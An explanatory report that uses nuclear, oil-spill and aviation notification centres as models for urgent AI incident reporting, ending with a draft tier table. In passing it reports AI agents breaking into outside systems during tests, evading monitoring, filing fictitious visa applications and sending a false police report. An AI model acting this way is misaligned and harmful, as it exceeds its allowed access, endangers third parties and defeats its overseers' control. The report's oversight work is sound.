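# Round-the-Clock Hazard Notification Centres as Models for AI Incident Reporting

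## What a round-the-clock notification centre does

A notification centre is an office staffed at all hours to receive urgent reports of hazards and pass them to people who can act. In the United States, companies that run nuclear reactors, chemical plants, ships or aircraft must telephone such an office when certain things go wrong, usually before they know the cause. The watch officer on duty writes down what the caller knows, judges how quickly someone must respond, and phones that person. Three American centres do this work, one for nuclear plants, one for oil and chemical releases, and one for transport accidents.

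People who work on AI safety have reason to look at these offices. During 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out computer tasks with little supervision) accessed the systems of outside organisations while being tested by their developers, and the affected organisations often learned of it only weeks later. A call on the first day would have let them look for damage while the evidence was fresh.

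### Three Mile Island, 1979

The nuclear centre took its present form after an accident in which telephone communication went badly. At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the second reactor at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, shut itself down after its feedwater supply failed. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. Part of the core melted. The plant declared an emergency nearly three hours after the shutdown.

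The plant then telephoned the regional office of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses and inspects reactors, in King of Prussia, outside Philadelphia. The office had not opened, so an answering service took the call and tried the duty officer at home, but he had already left for work. The agency learned of the worst accident in the history of US commercial nuclear power when its regional staff arrived at about 7:45 a.m. An earlier call probably would not have saved any of the core, since the agency would have had only the operators' mistaken account of the accident, but its experts could have started working on the problem sooner.

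Even after the call got through, headquarters struggled to keep track of events. Staff in Bethesda, Maryland, relied on ordinary telephone lines that jammed as the news spread, and much of what they heard came second or third hand. On the third day President Carter had the White House set up special lines to link the plant, the agency and the governor of Pennsylvania.

By then, staff in Bethesda had misinterpreted a radiation reading. That morning, Friday 30 March, the plant released some radioactive gas, and a helicopter crew measured 1,200 millirem an hour directly above the vent stack. (A millirem is a unit of radiation dose; by today's estimates an average American receives about 300 a year from natural sources.) A staff member in Bethesda had just calculated the dose people on the ground beyond the fence might receive if a certain kind of leak were under way, and had also arrived at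 1,200. The helicopter reading was passed on without its location, so it seemed to confirm his calculation. Senior staff told the state to evacuate people downwind. Pennsylvania's own radiation officials doubted the advice, and Governor Dick Thornburgh, after speaking to the agency's chairman, told people near the plant to stay indoors instead. A few hours later he advised pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave. Well over 100,000 people left over the following days, most of them without official instructions to do so.

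Someone on duty at the desk would have dealt with the first failure, and an open line would have dealt with much of the second. The evacuation advice failed for a different reason. By Friday the agency had plenty of staff on duty and an accurate number, but nobody had established what the number measured. A centre therefore also has to check where the first figures came from, when someone took them, and whether they were measured or calculated.

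The Nuclear Regulatory Commission quickly improved its telephone links with plants. Its review of the post-accident action plan lists, among other changes, direct lines between the agency and every operating reactor, in place by August 1980, and a better-equipped Operations Center with status displays and weather information. The agency's *Information Notice No. 82-15* (1982) announced a change to the back-up number that plants used when the dedicated line failed. It also described arrangements that seem to address, point by point, the problems of the morning of 28 March. The centre in Bethesda answered calls 24 hours a day and recorded them. Outside business hours, the regional offices diverted their numbers to it, so a plant that rang a closed office would reach a person on watch. Each region also kept a duty officer available round the clock.

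Checking the figures was harder to buy. A voice on a telephone passes on the speaker's mistakes along with the readings, and after the accident the agency considered a "nuclear data link" that would send instrument readings from the plant straight to the Operations Center. To decide whether the link was worth the money, its analysts put numbers on the good that the centre did. They assumed that:

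- 90% of accidents heading for a core melt would develop slowly enough for outsiders to help;
- in about half of those, the operators' judgement would fall short of the best available;
- the utility's own emergency team would be at its post 90% of the time, and would put things right in 75% of those cases;
- in the remaining 25%, the Operations Center would be available 90% of the time, and its staff would give the right advice about half the time, a rate held down by their dependence on voice reports.

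The product of 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.25 × 0.9 × 0.5 is a little over 0.045, so the analysts concluded that the centre as it stood cut the frequency of core melts by about 4.5%. They expected better data to make its staff about 50% more successful, for a further reduction of roughly 2%. At an estimated $8.5 million for the whole system, the link received a medium priority. The agency eventually settled for a more modest system, approved in March 1985, that used the electronic data utilities were already collecting for their own emergency teams and relied on the telephone to fill the gaps.

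Every input in that calculation is a guess, and the analysts themselves warned that the result was very uncertain. Still, on the same assumptions, the utility's own team rescues about 30% of cases, nearly seven times the centre's 4.5%, so most of the rescuing happens at the site and the centre catches part of what is left. The calculation credits the centre only for correcting operators. It leaves out the value of warning a governor in time and of not giving him bad evacuation advice, which is where the agency did worst in 1979. The 4.5% figure therefore probably omits the larger part of what a notification centre is worth.

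### From discovery to closure

A centre's work follows a fairly fixed order, as an invented case shows. Diesel begins leaking from a riverside fuel terminal at midnight. At two in the morning, a night-shift worker discovers the leak after seeing a sheen on the water. Two hours have already passed, so it matters a good deal whether a rule counts its deadline from the leak or from its discovery.

The worker, or a supervisor he has to wake, must then know to report the incident and have the number to call. The watch officer who answers asks what is in the water and how much, which facility it came from, who is responsible, and whether it is still flowing. Some of the answers will be wrong, so a competent watch officer records them as the caller's estimates.

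The watch officer then triages reports, sorting them by how fast someone must act and who that person is. A fifty-gallon spill in a closed dock can wait until daylight, but if it is drifting toward a town's water intake, the officer needs to wake whoever can shut the intake. The centre next relays the report to the other bodies that need it, above all to the responders, meaning those who can limit the harm themselves. In practice, relay often starts before the questioning is finished.

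The centre then follows up. By morning the fifty gallons may have become five hundred, and everyone who acted on the first figure needs to know the new one. A fuller written report may come days or weeks later. The centre closes the case when someone decides that it has nothing more to do and records why, or hands the matter to investigators.

Several of these steps went wrong at Three Mile Island. Discovery took most of three hours, and the call reached an answering service. On the Friday, nobody established where the helicopter had been, and the resulting misunderstanding soon reached the state. When questioning is weak, a fast relay can be worse than a slow one.

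### Three centres and their limits

The Operations Center belongs to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and is now in Rockville, Maryland. Its callers are licensees, the companies and institutions that the agency permits to run reactors or handle radioactive material. The agency defines the centre as the main point of communication and coordination among itself, its licensees, state and tribal agencies and the rest of the federal government when something happens at a reactor or with nuclear material. Employees trained to evaluate reports as well as receive them staff it 24 hours a day. Gallier (2020), in *The NRC's Operations Center*, notes that officers who can handle technical questions are always there, but most of the infrastructure stands vacant until an emergency activates it. The centre does not run the plant. After 1979 the agency aimed to monitor the situation, advise the operators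 as needed and, in an extreme case, issue orders. It also turned down an elaborate version of the data link that would have interacted with the plants' own systems, because it considered this inappropriate to its role.

The US Coast Guard staffs the National Response Center day and night. The US Environmental Protection Agency's web page *National Response Center* describes it as the federal point of contact for oil, chemical, radiological and biological discharges into the environment anywhere in the country and its territories. It also takes reports of railroad incidents and of suspicious activity or security breaches in US waters. Federal law requires whoever is in charge of the ship or facility involved to call, and the centre also asks anyone who witnesses a spill, a chemical release or a maritime security incident to ring the hotline.

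The Response Center's staff take initial reports and forward them. Its website states that it is "not a response agency", and it has no boats or booms. The EPA, however, describes those reports as activating the National Contingency Plan, the federal government's standing plan for spills, and with it the government's capacity to respond. The watch officer must notify the on-scene coordinator, the official the plan has already named for that stretch of coast or country, and the response begins with that notification. The centre does not claim that the reports it passes on are true. It publishes them by year, back to 1990, with a warning that no response agency has validated or investigated them. This is its main difference from the Operations Center, whose officers are there partly to judge whether a report makes sense.

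The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent federal agency that investigates air, rail, sea and road accidents. Its Response Operations Center in Washington (the "NTSB centre") has a watch officer on duty at all times. According to NTSB's *Report a Transportation Accident*, aircraft operators must notify the board immediately of accidents and certain lesser incidents. An accident, for this purpose, is an event in which someone dies or is seriously injured, or the aircraft is substantially damaged, between the time the first person boards intending to fly and the time the last person leaves. Witnesses have no such duty, but the board asks them to email a statement with a telephone number.

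The NTSB determines the cause of an accident and makes recommendations to those who can fine an airline or ground an aircraft, since it can do neither itself. It does not carry out rescues, and fire engines should already be on their way through local channels by the time an operator calls. The call is still urgent because wreckage gets moved, recordings get overwritten and witnesses go home. The NTSB centre is therefore a better model than the Coast Guard's for getting hold of evidence, but a less useful one for stopping harm in progress.

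### What belongs on another line

People easily confuse this work with related activities because it involves telling the authorities about safety problems. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) tries to distinguish three of them. The forum is an industry body whose information-sharing members, Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, build the most capable AI models. The paper describes information sharing as a continuous exchange of warnings and lessons among developers, researchers and governments before an incident occurs. Incident reporting is a formal notice from a company to an authority, triggered by a specific event and usually required by law or agreement. Incident response means containing the damage and recovering from it, and the affected developer mostly leads it.

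The distinctions are sound, but they do not include urgent notification as a separate category. The forum describes incident reporting only as industry informing authorities for awareness and oversight. A call to the Response Center eventually serves oversight too, but its first use is to alert a coordinator at any hour, and the centre has to pass the information on almost as soon as it arrives. A notification centre therefore works between the forum's reporting and its response. The forum comes close to the same point when it warns that a duty to report does not by itself create the capacity to respond.

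The forum also argues for reporting timelines that allow for thorough analysis, because a deadline that assumes someone has already found the root cause will produce unreliable reports. That is true of a full report, but it is a weak argument against an early telephone call, because older industries separate the two. The NTSB accepts a call as sufficient at first and may ask for a written report later, and the Response Center labels all the information it holds as initial. Nobody expects the first caller to know the cause. The forum's members are also among the companies that would have to report, which is relevant when judging its argument. Their other worry, that loose definitions would bury serious cases under trivial ones, deserves more weight, because a watch officer can call only a limited number of people in a night.

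The forum's kind of information sharing cannot replace a desk either. Its member firms signed an agreement in March 2025 to exchange information on flaws in models, threats to them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The forum says the first year brought concrete safety improvements at member firms, but it describes none of them. Even if the arrangement works as well as the forum claims, sharing has so far stayed among those firms, which leaves out a hospital or small software company whose servers an AI agent has entered.

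Investigation is easier to distinguish because its purpose is to establish why something happened, which can take a year or more. Investigators want the initial notification early and then want everyone to stop guessing, whereas responders have to act on those guesses.

Confidential reporting is the function least like taking an urgent call. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976 with money from the aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew voluntarily report things that nearly went wrong, often through their own mistakes. An airliner crash near Washington in December 1974 led to the system's creation. Some weeks before the crash, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same approach in the same way and survived, but the warning did not reach the crew that died. NASA's analysts remove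 names before they file a report. The FAA promises not to use the reports for enforcement, and it generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days.

People report honestly about themselves on those terms, but the terms would not work at an urgent desk, where the watch officer needs a name and a number to call back. The confidentiality does not cover accidents or crimes, and NASA passes accident reports to the NTSB and the FAA. The forum similarly argues that AI companies will share less if taking part in a sharing arrangement can trigger a legal duty to report.

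Most near misses, events that did no harm but created a foreseeable risk of it, therefore belong on the slower, voluntary line, and the forum takes the same view for AI. In aviation, some of the closest near misses are an exception. Airliners carry equipment that detects another aircraft on a collision course and instructs the pilot how to avoid it. If an aircraft is flying on an instrument flight plan and the pilot had to obey that instruction to avert a substantial risk of collision, the operator must notify the NTSB immediately, even if nobody is hurt and nothing is damaged. The operator emails the details, including the altitude and whether the crew took evasive action, and the board then decides how much of a response, if any, the event needs.

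## Deciding what must be called in, and how fast

Before anyone calls a notification centre, someone on shift has to decide whether the event must be reported, often at night and with incomplete information. The US reactor rules have been revised for more than forty years, often to make that decision easier. They sort events by how soon the Operations Center needs to know, and most of their triggers are things control room staff can observe directly, such as a pump starting or a siren network failing.

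### The reactor rules, tier by tier

The main list is the Code of Federal Regulations' *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, which the industry knows by its number, 10 CFR 50.72. Declared emergencies come first. Every plant has an approved emergency plan with four classes, and the shift has to match what it sees to one of them:

- An unusual event is a sign of trouble that calls for no protection of the public, such as a strong earthquake tremor at the site.
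- An alert means that the plant's safety has slipped substantially or may do so, for instance because a fire has damaged safety equipment.
- A site area emergency means that the functions protecting the public have largely failed or are likely to, as when a plant loses its outside power and its own generators together.
- A general emergency means that the core is melting or about to, and the containment building may not hold. Three Mile Island declared one in 1979.

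For every emergency class, the plant must telephone the Operations Center immediately after warning state or local authorities, and no later than an hour after declaring the emergency. For an alert or anything worse, it must also switch on, within the same hour, the data link that sends instrument readings to the centre.

The one-hour limit for calling starts at the declaration, so a shift that delays declaring also delays its deadline. Separate planning rules reduce this delay by expecting a plant to classify an emergency within 15 minutes of the instruments showing it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *General Electric Advanced Technology Manual*, a training text, covers emergencies that were never declared. If staff realise afterwards that conditions had met one of the emergency classes, they have an hour from that discovery to call. Plants often used to declare such an emergency and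 immediately end it, which the agency considers unnecessary.

Among events below the level of an emergency, only a departure from a plant's technical specifications must be reported within an hour. The specifications are the written operating limits attached to the plant's licence, and a plant may depart from them when safety requires immediate action and no step within the limits would be enough. Plants have used this provision to suspend parts of their security plans during hurricanes, and to send firefighters to a fire outside the gates, leaving the fire brigade below its required strength.

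The four-hour tier covers events that led to protective action at the plant. It applies when operators begin a shutdown required by the technical specifications, or when emergency cooling water enters the reactor because the water level actually dropped. An automatic or manual trip of a running reactor also counts, even if a faulty instrument caused it and there was never any danger.

A plant has eight hours to report weakened defences, even if no accident required them. Examples include finding both halves of an emergency spray system broken, or fire barriers missing between two sets of shutdown equipment. The same limit applies to losing a large number of warning sirens and to sending a radioactively contaminated worker to hospital. The plant need not call about small faults, such as one siren being out of action for a short time. It must call if a diesel generator starts because of a real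 loss of voltage, but not if the generator starts because a relay failed.

According to the training manual, shift staff who cannot tell whether an event qualifies generally report it. If engineers later decide that it did not qualify, the plant calls again to withdraw the report and explain why. There is no time limit on withdrawing. A mistaken report therefore leads to a second call, which takes much less time than debating definitions overnight.

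Under one of the four-hour rules, a plant must call if it plans a news release, or has told or will tell another government agency, about an event that bears on the health and safety of the public or staff or on the environment. The agency prefers the call to come before the release goes out so that it can answer the questions that follow. The manual excludes minor oil spills, broken lights on a water tower and peaceful demonstrations, and the plant does not have to file a written report afterwards unless the event meets some other test. The rule is easy to apply because it depends on the company's own communications, so the company cannot credibly claim not to have noticed the event.

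The Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification of physical security events* sets separate deadlines for security, and the most urgent is much shorter. A plant has 15 minutes to call once it has begun a security response to an actual or imminent attack, or once police or officials have warned it of one expected within 12 hours. The plant need only give the facility's name, the type of attack and whether it is imminent, under way or over. It may call the local police first.

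In the lower tiers, the deadline for reporting the same act depends on its effect. Tampering with a reactor's controls requires a call within an hour if it interrupts normal operation, within four hours if it could defeat the plan for defending the plant's vital equipment, and within eight if it does not interrupt operation. Staff also have four hours to report a newly discovered weakness that an attacker could use to defeat that plan.

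### How the tiers arose, and who wants fewer of them

In February 1980, eleven months after Three Mile Island, the first version of the rule required plants to report 12 types of significant event, all within an hour. The agency's *Regulatory Analysis for the Proposed Rule* gives examples, including a plant in an uncontrolled condition and an uncontrolled release of radioactivity. In 1983 the agency separated declared emergencies from other events, which it divided into one-hour and four-hour groups. It made minor changes in 1992 and created the eight-hour tier in 2000.

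In the early 1990s the agency proposed a four-hour limit for reporting serious events at sites that store spent fuel. Some commenters thought this was far too long and argued that the call should come within minutes if local authorities might have to protect people nearby. Another pointed out that reactors had only an hour to report much the same events. In response, the agency's *Notification of Events* (1994) specified that sites must report emergencies within an hour of declaring them, but it kept the four-hour limit for the rest. The agency said the deadlines for the two kinds of site need not match, because an event at a reactor could have worse consequences than a similar one involving stored fuel.

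The principle that deadlines should depend on the possible consequences later led to both longer and shorter limits. A 2003 rule in the Federal Register lengthened several of the storage-site deadlines from four hours to eight. Agency staff had suggested in 1999 that the deadline for security reports could also be extended, from one hour to eight, but after the attacks of 11 September 2001 the agency kept the one-hour limit because it might need to warn other plants quickly. The 15-minute rule followed in 2023. The 2003 rule also explains that a planned press release needs a call but no written report because press inquiries will have ended by the time a written report would be due, sixty days later.

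In 2018 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, petitioned the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to abolish immediate notification of non-emergency events. The agency's staff warned that dropping some of these reports could leave the agency too poorly informed about significant events and make those events less visible to the public, but thought the list of reportable events would benefit from updating. In 2021 the commissioners allowed work on a narrower change, provided it did not shift the reporting work to the agency's inspectors at the plants.

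The agency's *Proposed Rule* (2024) asked the commissioners to let the staff publish a plan to drop six required reports: emergency cooling discharges, most automatic starts of safety equipment, loss of a safety function, transport of a contaminated worker to hospital, major loss of emergency communications, and planned news releases. The staff argued that inspections and the written reports plants already file would cover the gap. One staff member formally dissented, saying that the work would fall on the resident inspectors and that the public would see less. Another proposed keeping the reports on safety equipment but allowing more than eight hours for them. As of 9 July 2026, the rule still required all six.

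The regulatory analysis estimated a small net saving, about $3.7 million over the life of the rule. The agency would save more on running costs than the industry would ($2.5 million against $2.0 million), so receiving a call costs at least as much as making one. A new desk with a long list of reportable events would therefore bear much of the expense itself. But the case for cutting the list rests on the agency's other sources of information, above all inspectors who work at the plants. An AI desk would start with no inspectors and no established practice of written reports, so it could not justify dropping much on that ground.

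### Sheens, quantities and lists

Oil and chemical rules use much cruder triggers. The person in charge must call the Response Center if oil leaves a film or sheen on the water, or discolours the water or the shore, so no one has to measure anything. For hazardous chemicals, a published list sets a weight for each, and a release of that much or more within 24 hours requires a call. The threshold is 10 pounds for chlorine and 100 for ammonia. In both cases, the person in charge must call "immediately" after learning of the release.

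The main strength of the sheen test is that a deckhand can apply it. But a trivial spill can leave a sheen too, so a trigger this simple leaves the watch officer to separate the serious spills from the trivial ones. The chemical list filters better, but someone has to estimate the weight released, and early estimates are often poor.

In aviation, operators must immediately report accidents and the serious incidents listed in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft*. The list includes a flight control failure, an in-flight fire, a mid-air collision, a crew member too ill to do their job, the loss of more than half the cockpit displays, and an airliner landing on a taxiway. The regulation defines an "incident" broadly, as anything that affects or could affect safety, but operators don't have to telephone about an incident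 unless it is on the list. The criteria for damage are equally specific. A dented skin or a bent fairing does not count as substantial damage, and damage to other people's property counts from $25,000.

The last entry, an aircraft that is overdue and believed to have had an accident, may be the most useful for other industries. The operator calls even though nobody has seen a crash, because it has lost track of something that can do harm.

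### When the clock starts

Some reporting deadlines start when the event happens, and others start when the reporter discovers it. The reactor rule's text counts non-emergency deadlines from the occurrence, but the agency counts from discovery if the event was already over by then. A plant must report a past event if it happened within three years of its discovery.

A 2010 oil spill in Michigan showed the weakness of starting the reporting clock at discovery. On the evening of 25 July, a 30-inch pipeline belonging to the Canadian company Enbridge burst near the town of Marshall. According to the NTSB's 2012 report on the accident, alarms reached the control room in Edmonton, Alberta, but the staff attributed them to a gap in the column of oil, which can form when a line shuts down. They restarted the pumps twice, and about four-fifths of the spilled oil escaped during the restarts. Residents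 had called the emergency services about the smell on the first evening. More than 17 hours after the rupture, someone from a local gas utility telephoned the control room to report oil on the ground. Enbridge called the Response Center about two hours later.

The spill came to more than 800,000 gallons, much of it in the Kalamazoo River and the creek that feeds it. Most of the harm happened over 17 hours when no reporting deadline applied, because the company had not discovered the leak. A deadline counted from the start of the leak would not have helped much, because the staff did not know there was anything to report. Such a deadline also gives a company that learns of an event too late a reason to keep quiet, since it is already in breach.

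The remedies have to address discovery itself. Since 2017, federal rules have given pipeline operators one hour to report after "confirmed discovery", defined as the point at which the operator can reasonably tell that a reportable event has happened, even from a preliminary evaluation. A company therefore cannot put off the deadline by waiting for its engineers to finish investigating. Calls from outsiders should count as well, since neighbours in Marshall smelled the oil long before staff in Edmonton believed their instruments. Every initial notification should also state when the event began and when the company found out, because the difference measures how well the company monitors its own systems.

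### The deadlines AI developers face

AI agents present a similar problem, since developers have sometimes learned only weeks later what their systems did. Yet Fischer and Presta, analysts at the Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank, find in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026) that no US federal law clearly requires a company to report an agent's breakout. In October 2026 the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that AI companies must report security breaches immediately, but RMF24's *Incydent z AI* (2026) notes that its statement specified no penalty. The task force has until early February 2027 to advise the president, and its head has said that it is considering mandatory reports, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

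California's statute, in the text given by Counsel Stack, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours. The urgent report need not go to that office. The developer must tell whichever authority is "appropriate", which may be a police force or a public safety agency, and so has to work out whom to call during an emergency. Reports must include the date of the incident but not the date of discovery, so an official cannot tell from the report whether it arrived on time.

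New York and Illinois will allow 72 hours from the beginning of 2027. In the European Union the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the code of practice that companies may sign to show compliance turns this into days. Counting from when the company learns that its model was involved, a first report is due within:

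- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

The shortest of these limits is 24 hours. In the agency's rules for stored nuclear fuel, that is the slowest tier for telephone reports, and those calls can wait for office hours. The European deadlines are also oddly ordered, allowing five times as long to report a death as a power failure. All these deadlines suit an authority that will read a report and consider what to do, but they are too slow for a hospital that needs to lock an agent out of its records that night.

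The definition of a reportable incident matters more than the reporting deadline. California's "critical safety incident" covers mainly events in which somebody is hurt or a catastrophic risk comes about, and New York and Illinois use essentially the same test. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met it. On their account, the European position is also unclear. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI reported the event to the EU's AI Office, although the Act's definition arguably did not cover it. The Office judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation. Shortening the deadline from 15 days to 72 hours changes nothing for incidents of this kind, because neither deadline clearly applies.

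### What could stand in for operating limits

Reactor staff can decide quickly whether to report an event because normal operation is already defined in writing. The technical specifications set the limits, the regulator approves them, and the staff on shift can check whether the plant has crossed one. AI developers have nothing quite like that, but there are three candidates for a substitute.

The rules a developer sets for a particular agent come closest. They state which systems it may reach, which tools it may use and what it may do without asking. US guidance published on 16 October 2026, as summarised in the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026), builds on such rules by defining a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set. An engineer can check, for example, whether the agent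 went outside its list of permitted addresses.

The definition is a poor trigger for a telephone call for two reasons. The limits may be "implicit", and an engineer cannot look up a limit that nobody wrote down. The action must also be uninstructed, which excludes an agent that an attacker has hijacked with planted text. A company whose servers the agent has entered needs the same warning in either case, and finding out whether the agent was hijacked may take days. The reactor rule avoids this second problem by making a trip reportable whether or not the signal behind it was genuine.

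Developers' published safety policies are a second possible source of reporting criteria. Most of them set thresholds for a model's capabilities and specify the precautions required at each one. A model crosses such a threshold over months of training and testing, so the thresholds are little help in deciding whether a sudden event must be called in.

The third candidate comes from Alejandro Ortega of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. Ortega's *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that each developer write a "national security case" before releasing a model. The case is a structured argument, backed by test results, that the model does not pose an unacceptable danger, for example because it cannot help a non-expert carry out a certain kind of cyberattack. An incident would be any event that weakens a claim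 in the case, and the developer would have to notify a government agency immediately, and at most 24 hours after discovering it.

Ortega offers this as an improvement on the OECD's definition of a serious AI hazard, which depends on whether an event "could plausibly lead to" grave harm. Suppose a developer learns that someone will use its model to amplify a cyberattack on a water plant. The people on call may include no expert on cyberattacks or water, and they could argue all night about what is plausible. With a written case, Ortega reasons, most of that thinking is already done.

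For his own main example the method works well. A developer has claimed that its model cannot meaningfully help a non-expert intercept communications at critical infrastructure, and then finds the model coaching someone through such an attack on an electricity substation. The claim is false, and anybody on shift can see it. Three other cases go less smoothly:

- An outside laboratory publishes a careful study showing that the model helps novices more than the developer's tests had suggested. This weakens a claim about as badly as anything could, but nobody needs to get out of bed for it.
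- A user talks the model into giving one piece of forbidden advice. Whether that "weakens" a claim that the safeguards hold depends on how much failure the claim allowed for, and Ortega leaves the standard of evidence open.
- An agent breaks into another company's servers during a test before release. His scheme covers only models already released to the public, so the event falls outside it, although he says that the method could in principle extend to earlier stages.

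Ortega recognises that developers would have a reason to claim as little as possible, since fewer claims mean fewer incidents. He suggests that the government review each case and insist on broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. But the broader the claim, the more an engineer on the night shift has to rely on judgement to decide whether an event weakens it, and Ortega criticised the OECD's definition for requiring that kind of judgement.

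His definition suits written reports better than phone calls. A safety case is a good place to record what a developer believes about a model, and a regulator should learn when that belief turns out to be wrong. But a watch officer needs to know whether something is happening that somebody could stop.

### A draft set of tiers for AI

The tiers below are this report's draft, and no government or company has adopted them. They follow the nuclear rules in basing urgency on an event's possible consequences, and the aviation list in naming events that a tired person can recognise. They apply both before and after a model's release, whether the agent acted unprompted, on a user's orders or under an attacker's control.

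| Call within | Counting from | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | The start of emergency containment | An agent is still active, without permission, on systems its operator does not control, or is endangering life or an essential service such as power, water or a hospital |
| 1 hour | Discovery | An agent has broken into or altered an outside organisation's systems, even if it has since stopped; someone has copied a model out of the developer's control; the developer cannot account for a running agent or a copy of a model |
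| 4 hours | Discovery, or the decision to publish or notify | An agent has disabled or evaded its monitoring, with no sign of effects outside; the developer has halted a training run or withdrawn a model on safety grounds; the developer plans a public statement about an incident or is telling another government body |
| Next working day | Discovery | Monitoring or shut-off controls turn out not to work, though nothing has gone wrong |
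| 30 days, in writing | Discovery | New evidence weakens a claim in the developer's safety case |

"Discovery" means the same here as it does for pipelines. It is the moment when anyone on the staff could reasonably tell, from a first look, that the event had probably happened. The time limit for reporting also starts when a credible message arrives from outside.

The 15-minute tier copies the security rule by counting from an action the company takes. An engineer who has begun cutting off an agent's network access has already decided that the matter is serious, so he does not also have to classify it. He stops the agent before making the call, just as reactor staff ring the police first. If nobody has noticed the agent, the 15 minutes do not start, and the one-hour tier applies once somebody does.

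Losing track of an agent or a model must be reported within an hour for the same reason that an overdue aircraft must be reported immediately. The entry for halted training runs corresponds to the shutdown that a reactor's limits require. It is the entry most open to abuse, since a developer could avoid the call by not halting the run. This drawback is probably tolerable as long as the call carries no penalty and takes ten minutes, but if calls led to fines, the entry would have to be removed. The public-statement trigger would add little when a company says nothing until a journalist calls, as Fischer and Presta report Google did after its Gemini model hacked three companies in an outside laboratory's test. In that case, the desk has to rely on the one-hour tier.

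As at the older centres, the first call need not explain the cause, which answers the objection developers will raise that an hour is far too short to understand what an agent did. The caller would have to name the affected organisation and say what the agent appeared to have done there and whether it was still doing it. The developer could withdraw the report later without penalty.

The Frontier Model Forum's worry about a flood of trivial reports is more serious, since agents under test may constantly try to enter outside systems. The draft therefore leaves out failed attempts unless the agent also evaded its monitoring, even though the nuclear security rule covers attempted intrusions. This will miss some useful warnings. The agency began in 1980 with one short list and one deadline, and took twenty years to arrive at three non-emergency tiers. An AI desk should also expect to revise its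 list after a year of calls.

Some events will also fit the table badly from the start. RMF24 mentions two kinds among the cases that Anthropic reported in the autumn of 2026: agents filed fictitious visa applications with the State Department, and one sent a false report of a killing to the Philadelphia police. None of them needed to break into anything. The police report could send armed officers to somebody's door, so it belongs in the top tier as a danger to life. The visa applications match no entry in the table, and reporting them could wait until morning. The NTSB's list had a similar gap for years, and the board did not add close calls in the air and wrong-runway landings until 2010.

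## Taking the call and judging its urgency

The watch officer learns about an incident from a caller who knows only part of what happened. The officer has to record enough for other people to act on, then decide how fast they should act. Notification centres give officers a standard set of questions to ask and rules for judging urgency from the answers.

### A call to the Operations Center

A 2025 Nuclear Regulatory Commission briefing describes how the agency's Operations Center takes a report. The watch officer first records the caller's contact details. The caller then explains which reporting requirement applies, what happened, who was involved, where, when and why, what the staff have done about it, and the state of the reactor and any affected systems. The officer issues an event notification number to identify the report.

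Suppose a reactor trips at two in the morning because of a faulty pressure signal. The caller gives his name and number and reports an unplanned trip, which must be reported within four hours. He says the control rods went in normally and cooling is stable. The officer always asks about the rest of the plant, so the caller also reports that one of the two emergency generators was already out of service for maintenance. The generator had nothing to do with the trip, and the caller might not have mentioned it without being asked.

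By naming the rule, the caller tells the officer how serious the plant thinks the event is. Newer regulations for commercial reactors, in eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating commercial nuclear plants*, require the caller to state the emergency class or say which of the one-, four- and eight-hour lists the event is on. Reactor staff can do this because they train with the rulebook. A hospital's computer manager who finds an unknown AI agent in the patient records could not, so an AI desk should ask only developers to name the rule.

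In an emergency, the officer also asks which emergency action level the plant has reached, meaning the written condition that determines the emergency's class. The officer then asks what could make the emergency worse and what would ease it. The officer may ask the caller to stay on the line to talk to the agency's managers, who decide whether to activate the wider response. A caller from the plant with one working generator might say that a storm threatens the power lines, and the managers could start planning for it. A caller who cannot answer probably does not understand the event yet, which the managers also need to know.

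The event number links later information to the first report. The agency publishes most reports on its website the next working day, though not security events. If a plant retracts a report, the agency keeps the number and the public entry and adds the plant's explanation.

### What the other desks ask

Anyone may call the Response Center, so its watch officers cannot rely on callers to know the rules. *How to Report*, a federal web page archived in 2008, lists 15 items that a caller should have ready if possible. They include the caller's name and number, the responsible party, the time and place, the source and cause, the material and its quantity, and whether it went into land or water. The list also covers the danger, any injuries, the weather, any evacuation, and which other agencies know or soon will.

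49 CFR 830.6 has a separate list for aircraft accidents. The operator gives whatever it knows of the aircraft's type and registration, its owner and pilot, its departure point and destination, and where it came down. It also reports how many people were aboard, how many were killed or seriously injured, the weather, the damage, and any explosives, radioactive material or other dangerous goods on board.

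The two lists overlap a good deal, but the Response Center's covers more of what may happen next, because its callers are often describing a release that somebody can still contain. The aviation list mostly identifies the aircraft and the people, since an accident is normally over by the time the operator calls. It also includes dangerous goods, to protect anyone who approaches the wreck. Neither list includes the nuclear question about what could make things worse. The Response Center's published list also omits whether the material is still escaping, though a competent watch officer would have to ask.

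### Telephone or written report

The Operations Center has an email address and a fax number, but the 2025 briefing tells licensees to report events and emergencies by telephone. The newer reactor rules let a plant send a four- or eight-hour report by another method if the report arrives on time and the plant confirms that the centre has received it. Emergencies and one-hour reports must still go over the agency's dedicated line or, if that line fails, by ordinary telephone or any other method that works.

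The condition about receipt puts the burden on the sender. An email can sit unread for as long as a message left with an answering service, and its sender may believe the job is done. On a telephone call, both sides know that the report has arrived. The officer can also ask questions, hear that the caller is unsure, and request that the plant keep the line open, which the new rules require it to do.

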